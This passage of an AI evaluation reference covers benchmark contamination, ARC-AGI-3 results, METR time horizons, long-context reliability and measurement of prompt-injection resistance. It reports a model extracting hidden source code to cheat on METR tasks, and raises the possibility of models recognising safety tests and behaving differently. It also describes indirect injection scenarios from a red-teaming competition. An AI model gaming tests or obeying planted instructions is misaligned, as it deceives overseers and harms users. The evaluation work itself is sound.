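Testers can also look for direct signs that a model has already seen the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a method that hides one answer option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Leading commercial models restored missing options from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, far more often than expected by chance. This is good evidence that they had seen the questions, particularly when the missing option is an odd wrong answer that would be hard to guess. It doesn't show how many of those questions they could have answered without having seen them.

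*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) looks at how quickly performance falls as a tester corrupts the input. It proposes that performance falls abruptly after a tiny change, such as random errors in 2% of the data, if the model has memorised the passage, and gradually if the model really understands it. The paper illustrates this by having GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem and a BBC article too recent to be in its training data. However, two texts can't establish a general rule, and a poem differs from a news story in more than familiarity. An abrupt fall could also have other causes. The household agent described earlier lost most of its success when synonyms replaced the names of objects, although nobody suggested it had memorised the answers.

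Wrong answers are often more informative than the score. On the hard version of the rectangle problem, a model that replies "25" has probably repeated the memorized answer to the original. One that replies "49" has applied the old method to the new numbers without accounting for the extra condition, which rules out a square. If a model sets up the problem correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, the new question may just have been harder. One answer is weak evidence, but a few hundred would show which error is most common.

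Researchers usually check whether one test is harder than another by giving both to people. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people labelled the old and new ImageNet pictures about equally well. Classifiers did worse on the new pictures, so their drop reflects a failure to generalise as well as a difference in difficulty. Human results are a less certain guide for language models, because what is hard for a person, such as recalling an obscure theorem, may be easy for a model.

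Ideally, a tester would vary familiarity while keeping the task the same. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) proposes doing this with chess positions that become steadily less familiar. The rules never change, and a chess program can evaluate every move. But unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play, so testers would have to match positions for difficulty before attributing a drop in scores to unfamiliarity.

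### Tests built to be new

ARC-AGI, the puzzle series based on Chollet's idea of intelligence, is designed to prevent memorisation by making every task different and keeping the scored tasks private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, a set of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting and then win. It scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also compared games in pairs, and treated two as too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

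People can solve all the games. In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, but by November several were close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists models' scores on all three versions, including these:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
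| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

High scores on the older puzzles did not guarantee a high score on the new games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tied on the first version and were two points apart on the second, but about 70 points apart on the third. GPT-5.6 beat Sonnet 5.5 on both older versions but did far worse on the newest. This isn't a clean test of distribution shift, because only the games require exploration and the models may have had different supporting software.

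That software greatly affects scores. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An alternative setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, depending on how much reasoning the model did, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter.

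GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with the adapter. It scored 70.3% without it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard comparison with 81.2%. Which model scores highest therefore depends on the setup.

Part of the rise since March must come from the change of software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score without changing the model. But the best standard score went from under 1% to 81.2% in about eight months, so the models themselves also improved greatly at these games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying every option.

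ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should succeed in the standard setup, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions. The adapter is closer to how a company would run its own model. A buyer would want the adapter score if the product preserves the model's reasoning in the same way, and the standard score if it doesn't.

### How a new test becomes familiar

A test can become familiar to models even if nobody leaks its questions. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public examples, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the training data would contain something similar to most private puzzles in that style. The benchmark's designers believe something like this happened to the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it.

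The same question arose over Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Anthropic finished the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the ARC-AGI-3 result with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, where it roughly tied with two other models. It worked out the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

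Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score. Both accept that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall. Most likely, Opus 5's general ability rose, but its ARC-AGI-3 score rose by more than that improvement alone would explain. We would need more results from unfamiliar games to estimate how much more.

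ARC Prize is already preparing a fourth version for early 2027, Faisal reports, with tasks that require new ideas.

### When a model recognises the test

Any test has features that ordinary work lacks. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize warns that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on the games, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

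A model may also respond to these features. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 found an example while checking Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning Gemini 3 called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. It had matched the layout to a test from its training and filled in the colours.

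The colour names alone probably didn't help Gemini 3 much, but they are evidence that it was treating the grids as ARC puzzles. If so, it could also draw on whatever else it had learned about solving them, and it might do worse on an equally difficult problem in an unfamiliar form. A tester could check by giving the model the same puzzles with the numbers shuffled, or as letters in a table, and comparing the scores.

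The same kind of recognition could distort tests of a model's behavior. A model that can tell a safety test from a real request might refuse a harmful instruction in the test and follow it elsewhere. The Gemini 3 example shows that removing a test's name from the prompt is not enough to disguise the test, though it doesn't show a model changing its behavior in this way.

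## How does reliability fall as tasks and conversations get longer?

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task than on a short one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle by its *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, even if it finishes them in ten minutes.

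### How METR fits the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as:

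S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β is 0.25, and

t = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. It is shorter because success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent that can do some very long tasks still fails a fair number of short ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It had too little data to estimate a 95% horizon with any confidence.

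GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. It therefore falls between agents A and B from earlier in this reference, one of which always solved the same tasks while the other had the same chance of solving each task.

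### Has the 80% horizon caught up?

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. This task length is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, which is the length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

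To see whether the 80% horizon is catching up, one needs both figures for the same model. METR's original estimates for three models were:

| Model | Added by METR | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

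The 80% horizon has grown a lot, but the 50% horizon has grown faster, so the gap between them has not narrowed and may have widened. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both horizons for GPT-5.

It is uncertain how much the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If the 80% horizon barely changed, the 50% horizon would be about 11 times as long. But the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them.

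The 80% horizon also depends on how the agent does on much longer tasks. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the agent is no worse at short tasks. This could account for some of the widening in the table.

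Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely increased as tasks lengthened from two minutes to 30, then rose steadily. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 fall in that flat stretch, where a small change in success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

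Errors in the human times affect the ratio of one horizon to the other less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the error multiplied every task's length by the same factor, it would cancel out in the ratio.

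More recently, cheating has made time horizons harder to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had run with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which it cheated.

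Horizons also appear much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about nine minutes, which is 177 times shorter. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

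The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on ECI, an index of many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR, so part of the gap may be conversion error. Impossible requests would also shorten the companies' figures, because no model can reach 80% success at any length if more than a fifth of the tasks people give it can't be done. Even so, a company that needs 80% success on its own work should not plan around a benchmark horizon of a day.

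### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose that for every minute of human work in a task, the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. Call the failure rate λ, and divide a task of length t into n equal slices. The agent gets through one slice with probability 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices get smaller, this approaches

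S(t) = e^(−λt)

At the 50% horizon, T50, S is one half, so λ = ln(2)/T50. Substituting that gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows:

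Tp = T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | If T50 is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/690 | 3.5 minutes |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. If all horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. Ord used the slower seven-month doubling time of early 2025 and got a delay of about four years.

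Ord argued that we should expect a constant failure rate if a task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to get every one right. That would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that repaired its errors could fail a subtask and still finish the task.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The half-life model fitted the first data reasonably well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's estimate of 15. But it predicts 44 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimate of 25, and about 4 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with an original estimate of just over an hour. The newer models fail more short tasks than their half-lives imply.

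A Weibull curve allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve and found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed position and wrote in 2026 that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

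For a given half-life, a falling failure rate makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% under a constant failure rate, and the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of it, compared with 1/69.

Ord had already raised another explanation for the same curve in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's failure rate stays constant within each task. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks, so 42% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 23% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. Of the attempts that last seven hours, only 8% fail in the eighth. The failure rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent still completes are easy.

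When β is below 1, as it is for GPT-5, success rates for tasks of different lengths are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao proves that fitting the curve more carefully can't determine which of these is happening.

Repeated runs give some evidence of whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a four-hour task of the same type, so the horizon for succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, used METR's data to estimate this pass^4 horizon and found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A single four-hour run is therefore less likely to succeed than four one-hour runs are to all succeed. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's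 revised conclusion.

That inference depends on the first hour of a four-hour task being no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao found that this can fail. In four experiments, Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and scored only the first steps, which both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those steps every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the loss. So a long task can be harder from the start, even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. But these tasks were artificial, and the result may not hold for METR's tasks.

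*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which generated tasks at controlled lengths and recorded 10,664 runs, comes closer to Ord's original model. It reports that a constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. The paper compared the constant rate only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, so a failure rate that drifted gently up or down could have been classified as constant. A threshold is the more dangerous pattern for operators because they can't predict the drop from good results on slightly shorter tasks.

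People seem to hold up better than the half-life model predicts. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The model assumes a constant failure rate, which would give 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square it. People may be better at noticing and repairing mistakes, but the human data also mix stronger and weaker workers, which makes the failure rate appear to fall, just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

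For planning, the half-life is a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, and probably too optimistic for anyone who needs 99%.

### When instructions arrive over several turns

The same task can be spread over several turns of conversation without adding any work. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing tests into smaller pieces that together carried the same information. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, a user might ask for a function that sorts a list, then mention that the list contains names, and later add that the function should ignore capitalization.

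Average scores were 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, models did nearly as well as on the original instruction, so dividing the wording into pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

The researchers ran each instruction several times and split the drop in scores into two parts. *Aptitude* is the score in a good run, at the 90th percentile. *Unreliability* is the gap between that score and the score in a bad run, at the 10th percentile. For example, a model might score 95 in a good run and 80 in a bad one when it gets all the details at once, but 85 and 40 when they arrive gradually. Its aptitude would have dropped by 10 points, and its unreliability would have risen from 15 to 45. In the actual results, aptitude fell modestly and unreliability more than doubled.

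All the models became very unreliable over several turns, including those that were steady on single messages. Laban and colleagues found that once a model goes wrong in a conversation, it tends not to recover. For instance, a model that guesses a missing detail early on may keep relying on its guess after the user has supplied the real one.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and agents have since become much better at long tasks, so the size of the loss may be different now. The simulated user also never said that an answer was wrong, as a real user might. If the loss is mostly in reliability rather than aptitude, and good runs are still nearly as good, it makes sense for users to replace a conversation that has gone wrong with a new one that gives all the details in one message.

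### Does irrelevant text do harm by itself?

Long tasks and conversations also fill the *context*, the text a model takes as input. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a limited set of outputs, and found that all three were less accurate with longer inputs. On LongBench, a set of questions about long documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000.

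The longer documents in the LongBench comparison come with different questions, which may be harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. On BABILong, where the researchers could locate the sentence that held the answer, the models used it least well when it was near the middle of the text. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in older language models.

Longer inputs reduce accuracy much more on some questions than on others. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to two older sets of questions. Accuracy fell markedly on HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from different articles, but stayed fairly stable on SQuAD, where a single passage holds the answer.

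Accuracy also depends on what the extra text contains. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the length-related loss in accuracy to rival passages, which offer a plausible but wrong answer. If a user asks for the Lisbon office's phone number, fifty pages of meeting notes may do little harm, while a list of forty other offices' phone numbers may do a lot. Real documents usually contain more rivals as they get longer, so users will still see accuracy fall with length. But removing near-duplicates and outdated versions should help more than just shortening the text.

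Longer contexts can also change the kind of mistakes models make. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them did worse at the longer length. Most became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000.

Some differences between agents appear only in longer tests. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which lengthens the description of the agent's surroundings, most models scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens. Scores began to diverge at around 32,000 tokens, and in longer settings the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best short-context score, at 96%, but GPT-5.2's accuracy was more stable as the context grew.

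### Systematic and random error

When a long run goes wrong, the agent may be making the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose an agent should refund a customer $100, and a tester runs the same request many times:

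| What the agent refunds | Average | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $110 | $110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| $90 or $110, equally often | $100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| $100 or $120, equally often | $110 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The last column is what the paper calls *error-incoherence*, the share of the error that comes from variance.

The paper applies this split to the failures of advanced AI, which would resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal if bias dominates and industrial accidents if variance does. Its main finding on length is that variance makes up a larger share of the error as models reason for longer and take more actions, even after accounting for task difficulty. That fits the results on conversations, where good runs stayed fairly good while the gap between good and bad runs grew.

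The random share of error can grow even when random error falls. For example, if longer reasoning cut bias² from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 50, variance's share of the error would rise from 50% to 83%. Testers should therefore report bias² and variance as well as the share.

The more serious objection is that inconsistent actions can serve a consistent goal. A strong chess player makes different moves from one game to the next but is always trying to win, so a tester would find a lot of variance in the moves and very little in the results. An agent trying to avoid refunds might reject one request, delay another and underpay a third. The longer it works, the more ways it has to pursue that goal, so its actions could look increasingly random even if its goal stayed the same. High variance on a test with one right answer is good evidence that an agent is unreliable at that test, but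 much weaker evidence that it has no stable goal.

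## How is resistance to attackers measured, and what do the tests find?

Unlike a confused customer or a broken tool, an attacker causes an agent trouble on purpose and can keep trying, so a test of resistance means little unless it also records how hard the attackers tried. Researchers have measured that effort in attempts, hours of expert work and computation.

### Success per attempt

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages. They made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from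 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job and the attacker a harmful goal. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Two judges decided whether an attack worked. One was a program that checked whether the agent took the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Every score had to be above 7 for the attack to count as a success. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only one judge.

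Attack success rates are much lower when the agent's reply must also pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53% of those, giving a success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5%, but its replies passed only 24% of the time, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A user who has lost money may not care that the reply contained a clue, so the higher figures matter more for many purposes.

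The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could read an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the conversation for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their conversations. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all conversations, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%.

Attackers in the competition had advantages they would rarely have in practice. They saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to provoke, and controlled text that the agent was certain to receive. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same advantages should do better.

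Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 only 12,000, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers. This is some reassurance about the ranking, but the number of attackers doesn't account for differences in their skill.

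A single participant could strongly affect the results. One person's template, with small edits, produced 63 of the saved successful attacks, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. The paper gives the success rate against tool-using agents as 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow depends on counting every attempt as independent evidence. If Gray Swan had run the competition again with different people, the new rate could easily have fallen outside it.

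The results of Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming competition, held in 2025, vary widely with the measure used. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports about 60,000 policy violations, or one for every 25 conversations (4%). The talk's summary gives an attack success rate of 100%, presumably because it counts a success if attackers broke an agent at all, however many conversations they needed.

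### Success within many attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5%, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 39% of the time, and within 1,000 attempts more than 99% of the time.

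Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off, as the competition shows. The final results cover 37 scenarios, so Opus 4.5 faced about 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Successes were concentrated in some scenarios that were much easier than others.

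The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another test of Opus 4.5, a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. It gives the attackers' success rate after three different numbers of attempts. The table compares these rates with two calculations. The first assumes that every attempt has a 4.7% chance of succeeding. The second assumes that 37% of scenarios never break and that each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance.

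| Attempts | Reported success | Same chance everywhere | 37% of scenarios never break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Splitting the scenarios into two groups fits the results well, but it isn't evidence that 37% of them are safe. A scenario that breaks once in 1,000 attempts would survive 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and a more persistent attacker would get through. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit the three data points equally well but predict different results for the thousandth attempt.

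However, an attacker can learn from a partial success, which makes the next attempt more likely to work than the last. In the arena, each model's successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of ideas by the end, even against the most resistant models.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again against the Claude and GPT models. Because agents are inconsistent, attackers can benefit from retrying an attack whether or not it worked the first time.

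The number of attempts a test should report depends on what would stop the attacker. Someone who sends malicious emails to one company may get only a few tries before an employee notices. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets a try with every AI agent that visits, and needs only one that follows them.

### Why headline figures can't be compared

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The figure 8.5% appears in three results, with a different meaning in each. In the arena, 8.5% of single attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against GPT-6 Astra on a collection of Gray Swan's saved attacks. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, where users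 try to get help that the model should refuse, so Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%.

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, while 8.5% per attempt would mean 74% within 15. This conversion is unreliable for the reasons above, but it shows that the same percentage can describe very different levels of resistance.

Recent system cards contain enough different figures that a reader can make the same model look strong or weak:

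| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, before safeguards | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Agent Red Teaming benchmark, 100 attempts | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
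| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Newer Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts, with safeguards | 8.5% |

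The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by four other sources. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Superalign. For Opus 4.8, the browser figure is from VentureBeat and the 100-attempt figure is from cozypet's *The model regressed. The harness shipped*. The remaining three figures are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Allowing more attempts raises the attack success rate on any one test, but the choice of attacks can matter more. The rate for Opus 4.8 is lower on one benchmark with 100 attempts than it is when the model acts as a browser agent without safeguards. Against Opus 4.5, the average attempt in the arena succeeded 0.5% of the time, while a single attack from a benchmark of very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time.

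The size of an improvement depends on the test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of attacks that succeeded fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own automated test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's collection of attacks. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, the same automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against, so Gray Swan's attacks are probably a better guide to how Astra would handle methods its developers hadn't prepared for.

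*Safeguards* are defences that developers train into a model or place around it, such as refusal training and filters that check inputs and outputs. In computer use, adding safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. Tests that include the safeguards around a model come closer to what customers use, but they don't isolate the model's own behaviour. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without its production filters but ran the Gray Swan test with safeguards on. Adding safety instructions can also help. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains such instructions, than through direct access without a system prompt.

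Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% seem the most directly comparable figures, since both are for 15 attempts on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first and second quarters of 2026, and the two figures would rank the models fairly only if Anthropic had used the same attacks and equivalent safeguards. The attempts are presumably drawn from a stored collection, not made by a person who learns from each one. If a scenario has 30 stored attacks and only one works, a random selection of 15 will include it half the time.

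A result of zero successful attacks needs the same careful interpretation. If Opus 5 withstood attack in all 129 browser scenarios, the calculation used earlier for clean trials would give a tester 95% confidence that attacks would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. That bound applies only to the same attackers making the same number of attempts, and better attackers could succeed more often.

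Some developers publish too little to allow even a rough comparison. In March 2026, VentureBeat looked at what developers disclosed about prompt injection. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included test scores but didn't separate them by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates.

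### How a fixed test can report zero

After the arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model that could accept them. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have earned a perfect score on a fixed test built from those attacks. Yet people had already beaten it in 13 scenarios, because they could change their approach when something failed.

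The researchers also released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Publishing them gives little help to anyone who wants to attack a commercial system. But a developer who tested one of those systems with them would almost certainly find that none of them work, and would learn almost nothing.

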